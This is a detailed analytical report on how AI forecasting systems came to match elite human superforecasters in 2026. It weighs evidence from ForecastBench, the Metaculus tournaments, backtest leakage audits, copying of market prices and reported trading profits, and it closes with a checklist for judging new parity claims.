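The superforecasters still led on both kinds of questions in April 2026, according to Good Judgment. They were still narrowly first overall on July 6, with a Brier Index of 69.3 (higher is better), on a leaderboard reproduced in Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Lightning Rod sells AI forecasting, and its own Foresight-v3, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, was fourth at 67.7, a difference equivalent to very roughly 0.01 on the Brier scale. Two other AI systems were even closer to the superforecasters.

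Ten days later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had likely reached parity with the superforecasters. "Parity" here means that the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, which does not prove that they were equally accurate. For each system, the institute calculated how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

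| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cassi's result is about what one would expect if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The xAI and Google DeepMind results are also compatible with equal accuracy, but they fit a modest superforecaster lead somewhat better. All four comparisons use the same superforecaster forecasts from 2024, so they are not independent evidence.

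AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions and shows results about ten days after an entry is submitted. Until shortly before then, only one entry, from Google DeepMind, had done so. The institute notes that AI may have an advantage on these questions because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and calculating historical frequencies, which computers do quickly and cheaply.

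More surprisingly, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time any AI system had done so, and an anonymous entry did too. The institute considers these questions the better test of humanlike forecasting because they often concern one-off events, for which no data series gives an obvious starting point. According to Dominus, an AI system first passed the median on June 29. Cassi still led in August, but by too little to show that it was the better forecaster. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

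Cassi's general design had changed little since the winter. The company told the institute that it had improved how the system gathers, organizes and combines information, and had connected it better to relevant data sources. In 2024, a system that used GPT-4 with much the same sequence of searching, filtering, reasoning and averaging was much less accurate than an ordinary forecasting crowd. Better underlying models probably explain most of the difference between the two systems' results, though nobody has run the 2024 software with 2026 models on the same questions.

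Earlier claims of parity had weaker support. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system that scored 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111. That system was tested on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, so its searches could have returned information about the outcomes. The systems in the July report made their forecasts before anyone knew the answers.

### How well the projections did

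At first sight, AI reached parity slightly ahead of schedule.

| | Projected in October 2025 | Projected in early 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market questions | March 2026 | August 2026 | An AI system first ranked higher on June 29, 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 | November 2026 | Statistical tie reported in July 2026 |

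In the overall row, the projections are for the date when the AI trend line would reach the superforecasters' score, but the result in the July report is only that the remaining gap was small enough to be chance. A gap normally becomes that small before it closes. The superforecasters were still first on July 6, so any actual crossing came after that date.

The projections also covered different systems from the ones that reached parity. The October 2025 trend described off-the-shelf models without access to news. The early-2026 rate came from comparing one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a Grok entry that could search the web and averaged eight forecasts, so it reflected both better models and better tools. The systems that tied with the superforecasters in July 2026 were outside entries, which could use search, special training and averaging. Their success is weak evidence of whether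 the original projection for off-the-shelf models was right.

That projection may be close. In November 2026, after talking with researchers at the institute, Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialized forecasting systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. Adding six months to the July result gives January 2027, about two months after the projected date. But six months is an informal estimate, and people normally use ChatGPT and Claude with web search, which the models in the October 2025 trend didn't have. The institute also told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard for models without market prices or other help, so the clearest evidence on progress in the models themselves may soon disappear.

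The simple trend line still did better than many people's expectations. Before the October 2025 update, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In a survey by the institute, which Good Judgment quotes, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the 2024 superforecaster baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the baseline is harder than tying with it, so these predictions haven't strictly failed yet, but the summer 2026 results make 2030 and 2033 look much too late.

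Anyone using forecasting accuracy as an early sign of AI judgment can estimate the pace of progress fairly well from this record, but not exact dates. The best AI systems went from far behind a Metaculus crowd to roughly level with superforecasters in about three years. The intervals around the two November 2026 projections were each about two years wide, and the March 2026 projection put parity about eight months later than the institute reported it.

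A new set of human forecasts would be better evidence than another extrapolation. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Alexander's November 19 article still cites the July report as its evidence from ForecastBench and mentions no results from a new round. Results will come in gradually after the superforecasters submit their forecasts. Many dataset questions resolve within weeks, but only 57 of the 90 market questions from the 2024 round had resolved two years later.

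## Metaculus tournaments between bots and professionals, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus's tournaments compare bots and people more directly than ForecastBench does, but on far fewer questions. Their 2026 results are broadly consistent with the parity that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July. As recently as mid-2025, the bots had lost to the Pros by a wide margin and showed no sign of catching up.

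### How a season works

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions between January and April 2026. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Others required a choice among several answers or a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

Metaculus sampled 99 of these questions at random, and ten Pros answered them. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period, and neither side could see the other's forecasts.

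The ten bots on the team were chosen for their results on the remaining questions, much as the Pros had been chosen for their past results on the site. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. A negative head-to-head score means the bots did worse than the Pros.

Some bot makers found that on numeric questions where the answer had to be a whole number, such as aircraft deliveries, they could score higher by putting no probability on the decimals in between. People enter these forecasts by clicking on a screen and can't easily do the same, so Metaculus changed the format of those questions. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so weak bots aren't penalized for their worst errors.

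### Six comparisons in two years

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. Bots also competed in a fall 2025 tournament, but the series has no Pro comparison for that season.

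If the Pros gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question 80%, a score of −11.3 means the bots gave it about 71%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 79%.

The Pros won by a statistically significant margin in three of the first four seasons, and the bots got their two worst scores in the last two of those seasons. AI models improved a great deal over that year, so the bots' lack of progress needs explaining.

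Part of the answer is that the measurements were too noisy to show a trend. Metaculus pointed out in October 2025 that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in every season. That figure lies within all four seasons' uncertainty intervals and is almost exactly the average of the four scores when more precise seasons are given more weight.

The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. In early 2025, Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, and bots did badly on both.

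| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

The new question types can't be the whole explanation, because on yes-or-no questions alone the bots scored −14.8 in Q2 2025, no better than their scores in 2024.

The Pros may have improved too. They had practiced together for a year and had better AI tools for research, although those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped more than the tools. If both the bots and the Pros improved, the gap between them could have stayed the same.

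There is some evidence that the bots were improving. Metaculus runs its own house bots, which use different AI models with nearly the same prompt. Its GPT-4o bot finished 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, which is consistent with stronger competition. But ranks depend on who enters, Metaculus made small changes to this bot over this period, and the ranks of a similar bot that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and fell with no steady decline.

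Many bot makers also did not use the best model available. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest in Q2 2025, and the house bot that used it came second overall, but most participants avoided it because of its cost. Progress in AI models therefore took a while to reach the tournament.

### What changed by spring 2026

The improvement from Q2 2025 to spring 2026 was 18.8 points, with a 95% interval of very roughly 9 to 28, so luck alone is a poor explanation. Easier question types don't explain it either, because with the spring mix of questions the Q2 2025 scores would still have averaged about −18.7 instead of −20. The Pros also had three days per question in spring, up from two.

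Better models probably account for much of the change. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers after the spring tournament, the ten best-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later version for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Of the 33 features tested, using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with a bot's score, at 0.42, but with that many features, a correlation of that size could be a coincidence. The software around the models had improved too.

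The series can't show when the bots caught up, because more than six months passed without a Pro comparison. The bots might have improved steadily over that time, or most of the improvement might have come after a single model release.

Extending the trend is even riskier. A straight line from Q2 2025 to spring 2026 rises by about 2 points a month, and extending it to summer would have predicted a lead of about 7 points for the bots over the Pros. The two groups finished level, and the change from spring to summer was well within chance (p = 0.784).

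The tournaments are a poor source of early warning. The bots had their worst score yet in the last comparison before they drew level with the Pros. The spring 2026 tournament ended in April, but Metaculus did not publish the result until September 2. In May, *AI forecasting in 2026* still described the Pros as ahead by a large margin, because the most recent published comparison was from the previous year.

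### How many questions would settle it?

The spring interval contains enough information to work out how large a tournament would have to be to detect a small lead.

1. The interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. For 99 questions, that is about 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is 3.62 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 1.83 points.
2. The standard error is the spread (standard deviation) of the scores on individual questions divided by the square root of the number of questions. The spread is therefore 1.83 × √99 ≈ 18.2 points.
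3. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about (2.8 × spread ÷ difference)² questions. For a difference of 2 points, that is (2.8 × 18.2 ÷ 2)² ≈ 650.

A single season of 99 shared questions has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true 2-point lead. Collecting 650 questions would take more than two years at about 100 a season and three seasons a year, and the bots would change a lot in that time.

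Two points is not much less than the 2.6 points a forecaster loses by saying 70% whenever the true chance is 80%.

The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, with an interval about 1.7 times as wide. If summer had about 100 shared questions, the spread across questions was roughly 32 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,000 questions. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the Pros a lead of about 1 point, with an interval from a 4-point lead for the Pros to a 2-point lead for the bots. That rules out a bot deficit as large as those of 2024 and 2025 but doesn't show which side is now better.

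In spring, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions. If each question were a coin toss, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The averages were so close because many of the bots' wins were larger.

A forecaster can win most questions just by being slightly more confident, so winning more questions doesn't by itself show that the Pros were better. If the Pros forecast 95% and the bots forecast 90%, the Pros gain about 5 points if the event happens and lose about 69 if it doesn't, so one miss cancels nearly 13 wins. The average score is the better guide because it accounts for the size of each win. The split still suggests that the two teams made different kinds of forecasts, even though their averages were similar.

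### Why individual Pros can lead while the teams tie

The individual rankings look better for the Pros than the team scores do.

| Season | Pros in the top ten | Best bot's place |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 10 | 11th |
| Spring 2026 | 9 | 10th |
| Summer 2026 | 6 | 5th |

In spring, the ten Pros averaged 22.6 peer points per question. Six members of the bot team made the combined top 20, and they averaged about 18. The average Pro was more than 4 points ahead of even these better bots, but the Pro team's lead over the bot team was only 1.25. Combining forecasts must have helped the bots more than it helped the Pros.

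This is probably because each Pro had already benefited from reading the others' forecasts and arguments before settling on an answer. The Pros may have corrected many of their mistakes this way before Metaculus took the median. The bots worked separately, which left more errors for the median to cancel.

The rankings also make the Pros' lead look more certain than it is. GreeneiBot2, the best bot in spring, averaged 20.5 points with an interval of 14.4 to 26.5, which includes every Pro's average. Ranking by total points also lowers the rank of bots that miss questions because of technical failures or late entry. Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th after answering 71 of the 99 questions, but its average of 23.2 would have put it fifth.

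The change from nine top-ten places to six calls for similar caution. The summer tournament had 274 bots, up from 173, so there were more chances for one to reach the top by luck. The larger field didn't help when all the bots were combined. According to Wilson, the team that took the median of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

### The Metaculus Cup

The bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a public contest with $5,000 in prizes that gives new and experienced forecasters topical questions each week (Metaculus, 2026). House bots did well against the full field but less well against people who took part regularly.

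| Cup | House bot's model | Place among all entrants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The spring bot finished in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of regular participants. Most people answer too few questions to build up a high total score, while a bot can easily answer nearly all of them.

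Specialized bots have done much better. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that an entry from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. These were the leaders of the summer Cup on August 20, eight days before the fall Cup opened:

| Place | Forecaster | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Human | 620.6 |
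| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places. Alexander later cited the Cup, along with ForecastBench, as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros. With so many entrants and a limited number of questions, luck has a large effect on who finishes near the top. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has an interest in AI doing well, still calls these results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions." Top human forecasters also already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so the Cup doesn't compare AI with unaided people. Even so, the results are a big change from August 2025, when de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people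 on social and political questions.

### What a scaffold is worth

The house bots also help separate progress in AI models from progress in scaffolds. They are close to off-the-shelf models, though they search the news and combine five forecasts. If an outside bot does much better than a house bot using a similar model, the outside bot's scaffold is the likely reason.

| Season | Best standard house bot's place |
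|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 |
| Q4 2024 | 6th of 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 1st of 45 |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd of 96 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 |

Through mid-2025, Metaculus detected little benefit from elaborate scaffolds. The Q2 2025 winner, Panshul42, wrote separate research reports on historical rates and on each case's details, then combined five forecasts from several models. It finished ahead of the simple o3 house bot, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered most.

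That changed in the fall. By then, 34 of 39 bot makers in a survey were using a leading model, so they could no longer get far ahead just by picking a better one. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone has access to similar models. The models may also have become better at using search and other tools.

*AI forecasting in 2026* puts a number on the advantage. The top five scaffolded bots in fall 2025 beat their plain equivalents by 5 to 11 peer points per question, while leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing one by the other gives:

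- 5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6 months
- 11 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 12 months

The often-quoted figure of nine months is the middle of that range. It applies to the best scaffolds, not typical ones, and it is inflated because choosing the top five after the results are known favors bots that were lucky. However, the comparison leaves out the benefit of basic search and averaging, because the house bots already had both.

Letting a model reason for longer can bring a similar gain. In spring 2026, the house bot that used GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort averaged 11.3 points against the other house bots, while the one at the standard setting averaged 4.6. The higher setting won in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested.

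Good scaffolds don't seem to require large teams. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring, and some of the top ten in fall 2025 took less than 40 hours to build. Making more model calls per question may help. The fall winners made about 28 and the non-winners about seven, but surveys like these can't show whether the extra calls caused the better results.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a separate leaderboard that measures progress in the models themselves by running major models with a fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions. It updates as questions resolve, so it tracks the pace of improvement better than the seasonal matches do. In May 2026, the best model was about 16 points behind the Pros, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released about a year and a half apart. If the trend continued in a straight line, models run this way would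 pass the Pros around June 2027.

The nine-month estimate implies an earlier date. If scaffolded bots matched the Pros in spring 2026, plain models would do so around the end of the year, which is also when Alexander expects it. But the spring tie took a team of ten bots, and the best single bot was 4.5 points behind the Pro team. Closing that gap at 0.9 points a month would take another five months, which moves the estimate close to the leaderboard's date of June 2027.

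## Checking whether parity with elite forecasters is real

Researchers began announcing in 2024 that AI could forecast as well as good human crowds, and critics soon found serious problems with those claims. The 2026 results are much stronger, mainly because the AI systems had to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. Critics still have reasonable objections, though some also apply to the human forecasters.

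### Human forecasts from 2024

Eight days after the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity on ForecastBench, Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago." All 39 made their forecasts in July 2024, and AI developers have kept improving their systems since.

The superforecasters also worked under worse conditions than usual. Even a basic project for a Good Judgment client typically involves at least 16 superforecasters per question, as well as separate people who challenge the forecast, and updates as news arrives. ForecastBench averaged about half as many superforecasters per question and allowed no later updates. AI developers can also study the now-public templates and data sources of the dataset questions, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

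Good Judgment reports that AI has not equaled its superforecasters in client work, but it gives no scores and concedes that the sample is small. It would also lose business if clients decided that AI was just as good.

The institute accepts part of the criticism. It warns in its report that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three of them had dropped back below. The overall scores have since stayed very close, and Harford's October column lists the superforecasters at 68.9 on the Brier Index and the best AI system at 68.8.

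The human forecasts date from July 2024. Superforecasters may well have improved since then, if only because they can now use AI for research, and the 2024 scores wouldn't reflect that. The age of the forecasts doesn't otherwise automatically favor AI, because a forecast doesn't become less accurate as it gets older, and the difficulty adjustment could err in either direction.

Metaculus's contests address much of the objection. The Pros forecast alongside the bots and can discuss the questions, and the two teams were statistically tied in both spring and summer 2026. The large lead for the Pros that Good Judgment cited in July came from contests that ended by mid-2025.

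Nobody has tested AI against a permanent team of superforecasters that updates its forecasts over months, so this part of the objection stands. Good Judgment has proposed such a contest, with questions from real decision makers. It expects the institute's new superforecaster round to replace the old scores but fix little else.

### Copied market prices

On ForecastBench's market questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment calls this copying the answer key and suspects that leading systems do something similar by looking up live prices.

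A high correlation is weak evidence of copying by itself. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so any two well-informed forecasters will agree on most of them. It is more useful to ask whether a system does better than it would by copying. Dominus calculated what pure copying would have earned as of August 11, 2026:

1. The market price on the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.076935 across the question pool.
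2. Forecasters saw a price that was ten days older. On questions where both prices are known, the older one was worse by 0.007594, so a copier's average score would be about 0.084529.
3. On the Brier Index, that is (1 − √0.084529) × 100, or about 70.9.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
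| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The top two rows come from 30 runs in which the institute's plain models answered the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of them, typically by about 16 points. Without it, the models did barely better than always answering 50%, probably in large part because they had no search tools and knew little about recent events. Even with the price, they scored worse than if they had submitted it unchanged. Most of a plain model's score on market questions therefore comes from the human crowd's forecasts.

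Copying can't explain Cassi's score in the same way, since it is almost six points above the copying line, but luck could explain some of that margin. When Dominus tested 527 entries one at a time, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. These counts include a correction for the number of tests, because with hundreds of entries a few will beat the market by chance.

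Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that both should be judged individually because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters but a weaker one for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for a high score that probably came from many of the same questions.

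The figure of 442 also overstates how badly the entries did. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, but the test used the newer price, which was not in any forecaster's prompt. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. The other 69 did better, though Dominus did not test whether chance could explain their margins.

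The superforecasters saw prices too, on all 90 of their market questions. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Access to the price therefore gave neither side an unfair advantage, but it makes a tie more likely because everyone starts from the same number.

Comparing how much each side improved on the market is more informative. Cassi beat the market's Brier score by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, a difference of 0.005. Combining the uncertainty in Dominus's two estimates gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.024 on either side of that difference. The finding of parity on market questions is therefore very imprecise, because the data are compatible with anything from a Cassi lead of about 0.03 to a superforecaster lead of about 0.02. A superforecaster lead of that size would be larger than their whole measured improvement on the market.

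The evidence that an AI system does not need the crowd's price is better, although it comes from past events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater on 76 ForecastBench market questions. The researchers varied its access to search and to the market price separately, and blocked the major prediction markets' websites so that the system could not look up the price.

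| Brier score (lower is better) | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With the market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. A system that could search but never saw the price did better, so it seems to have found useful information on its own, unless its searches turned up the answers.

### Leaked answers

Testing AI on past events takes little time or money because the outcomes are already known. The danger is that information about those outcomes reaches the AI.

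In September 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The bot used GPT-4o and a search tool restricted to articles from before a set date. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. This measure is crude because a forecast of 51% gets as much credit as one of 99% when the event happens.

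Readers quickly found a flaw in the date restriction. One of the researchers' example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the forum version of the announcement, a reader searched Google for the topic, excluding anything published after October 1, 2023. The top result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The article's hidden date tags also gave the year as 2022, so the bot's software would probably have let it through.

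Removing updated articles would not solve the problem. Another commenter pointed out that search engines rank pages by what interests people now. If Israel did attack, old articles that had predicted an attack would rank higher than those that had dismissed the idea, and a bot reading the top results would lean toward the correct forecast without seeing any leaked facts. Paleka and colleagues give a real example, in which a search restricted to earlier dates returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College that was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

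The choice of past questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen by 2030, and a researcher includes it in a 2025 test because it has already resolved. The answer must be yes, since a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

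FiveThirtyNine did much worse when Danny Halawi, who had led the 2024 study that paired GPT-4 with news searches, tested it on different questions. Its Brier score was 0.195, while the crowd's was 0.141. One commenter reasonably wanted someone else to check this re-test before trusting it. But the bot also failed a consistency test, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance of having one before 2040. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

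FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* adds that the bot beat the crowd only after its makers had statistically adjusted its forecasts, and asks whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted the same way. FutureSearch discloses a stake in the answer, since a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete, but the question is still worth asking of any such comparison.

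#### The AIA Forecaster's audit

Alur and colleagues handled these problems much more carefully. Their system narrowly beat the superforecaster median, 0.1076 to 0.1110, on 498 past ForecastBench questions. Like FiveThirtyNine's makers, they adjusted the AI's forecasts, in their case by moving them away from 50%, so that 70% becomes about 81%. They then adjusted the superforecasters' forecasts in the same way, by the amount that most improved the superforecasters' score, and the AI system still scored better.

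They also used an AI judge to look for leaks in the search results and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. The judge had caught 16 leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. From this they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained a leak. To see whether the leaks affected the score, they recalculated it in two ways, using a simpler version of the system.

| Treatment of suspected leaks | Brier score |
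|---|---|
| Left in | 0.1159 |
| Every flagged response removed | 0.1161 |
| Questions with five or more flags scored as 50% guesses | 0.1166 |

The changes are reassuringly small, but both checks can remove only the leaks that the judge flagged, and it missed more than a third of the leaks in the sample. A rate of 1.65% per search result could also affect many questions, because the system runs ten separate research agents on each one. If the agents read 50 results between them and leaks were spread evenly, the chance of at least one leak on a question would be 1 − 0.9835⁵⁰, or about 56%. In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and many may reveal little about the outcome.

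A few leaks could account for the system's lead. A lead of 0.0034 per question over 498 questions adds up to about 1.7 points of squared error. A leak that moves one forecast from 50% to complete certainty in the right direction saves 0.25, so seven such leaks would be enough. Making a clearly inferior system look equal would take many more, so the result is better evidence of rough parity than of an AI lead.

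Newer filters have not eliminated leaks either. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed a purpose-built filter and found that 1.37% still revealed events after the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) recommends that researchers replace date-filtered live search with saved snapshots of the web.

The only complete solution is to forecast events that haven't happened yet. Alur and colleagues ran a test of this kind in August 2025. On 64 prediction markets that closed within days, their system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. As they acknowledge, 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart, and no superforecasters took part.

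### Questions that favor one side

The same Bridgewater system also shows how much the choice of questions can matter. It clearly beat the market price on ForecastBench's market questions, but Alur and colleagues then tested it on 322 heavily traded prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, asking about each one on five dates.

| | AI system | Market price | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
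| ForecastBench market questions (76) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Busy markets (1,610 forecasts) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

On the busy markets, the price was more accurate than the AI system, probably because more traders, with more money at stake, had already found most of the relevant information. The AI system's forecasts still added information that the price lacked, since a mixture of about one-third AI and two-thirds market was more accurate than either alone. Someone who saw only the ForecastBench result would have overestimated the system, but they would have missed its usefulness if they had looked only at its loss to the market.

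Good Judgment argues that some of ForecastBench's market questions are really dataset questions. Its examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer either fairly well using past statistics, which help less with the unusual political situations that Good Judgment's clients ask about. If many market questions are like this, Cassi's high score on them is weaker evidence of humanlike judgment.

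#### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* compared how accurately an AI system, the market and superforecasters had predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system was about as accurate as the market. Harford, a columnist at the paper, also reports this result. The details below come from Good Judgment's summary, which is not a neutral source.

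The AI system may have tied because it "relied heavily on market-based trackers," as it wrote in its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting. The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

Superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates. Good Judgment also says that after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung toward an end to Fed rate increases, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. It argues that an AI system anchored to market prices cannot avoid this kind of overreaction.

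That weakness is plausible, but rate decisions are a poor way to measure it. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can include only about 14 decisions. Saying 100% instead of 92% before a cut improves the Brier score by 0.0064. If the Fed had left rates alone, the same choice would have worsened it by 0.154, 24 times as much. Fourteen decisions are too few to show whether forecasters who say 100% are perceptive or overconfident.

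The superforecasters' longer record is better evidence. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* analysis that found them 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that they also did better than Polymarket across 25 central bank decisions. These results suggest that superforecasters have an edge on interest rates, even if AI has caught up on other questions. The *Financial Times* test of the AI system also used past decisions, and although it had safeguards against leaks, any leak would have helped the AI. Its tie with the market is therefore more likely to overstate its accuracy than to understate it.

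### Trading profits

Some of the most dramatic evidence for AI forecasting comes from people who say they have made money with it. Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reported in the summer of 2026 that the founder of Preseen had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

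Turning $35 into $2 million means doubling the money almost 16 times, or about once every two weeks. If the account is accurate and the profit came from many separate trades, luck on a few large bets is an unlikely explanation. Alexander believes the founders but had only their word for the figures. Companies that lost money also have less reason to tell a blogger about it, so a few success stories don't show how well AI traders do in general.

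Even a real profit doesn't show that a system forecasts better than elite humans. A forecaster in a tournament has to answer every question, but a trader can skip the ones where the market is probably right. The Bridgewater system was less accurate overall than heavily traded markets, but its forecasts contained information that the market prices didn't reflect. A trader with a system like that might make money by betting only on questions where that information gave them an edge, as long as fees didn't exceed the gains.

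AI systems can also work faster and longer than people. Alexander says a person may need hours to find and study one mispriced market, and can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets a week. The founder told Alexander that the $2 million could not grow at the same rate for another seven months, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

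*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that no forecasting model based on polls could have made money against Kalshi on presidential contests, where people had traded more than $200 million. One model clearly beat Kalshi on races for individual House districts, but those contracts were only six days old and had attracted less than a thousandth of the money in Kalshi's election markets. A trader who trusted Polymarket's prices over Kalshi's would have earned 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contests but lost money on the races for governor. In one case, the profit came from an exchange's rules rather than better forecasting.

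Stock market returns are even harder to interpret. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, lists what a credible claim should include, such as realistic trading costs, results under different market conditions, the largest losses along the way, and an estimate of how much money the strategy could handle. The founders' figures, as Alexander relays them, include none of these.

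Public trading contests would be better evidence. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes one in which AI agents search the web and trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. The organizers select the Kalshi markets, but the agents have to find their own on Polymarket, so a profit there could reflect skill at spotting neglected markets as much as skill at forecasting.

The reported profits are evidence that AI systems do more than repeat the market price, since a trader who agrees with that price can't expect to profit by trading at it. They are much weaker evidence of parity with superforecasters, because none were trading under the same conditions.

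### A checklist for new parity claims

1. Did the AI make its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes? If not, a lead of a few thousandths of a Brier point could easily come from leaks.
2. Did the humans answer the same questions at about the same time? If not, check how old their forecasts are and how the researchers adjusted for difficulty.
3. Who were the humans, how many worked on each question, and could they discuss and update their forecasts?
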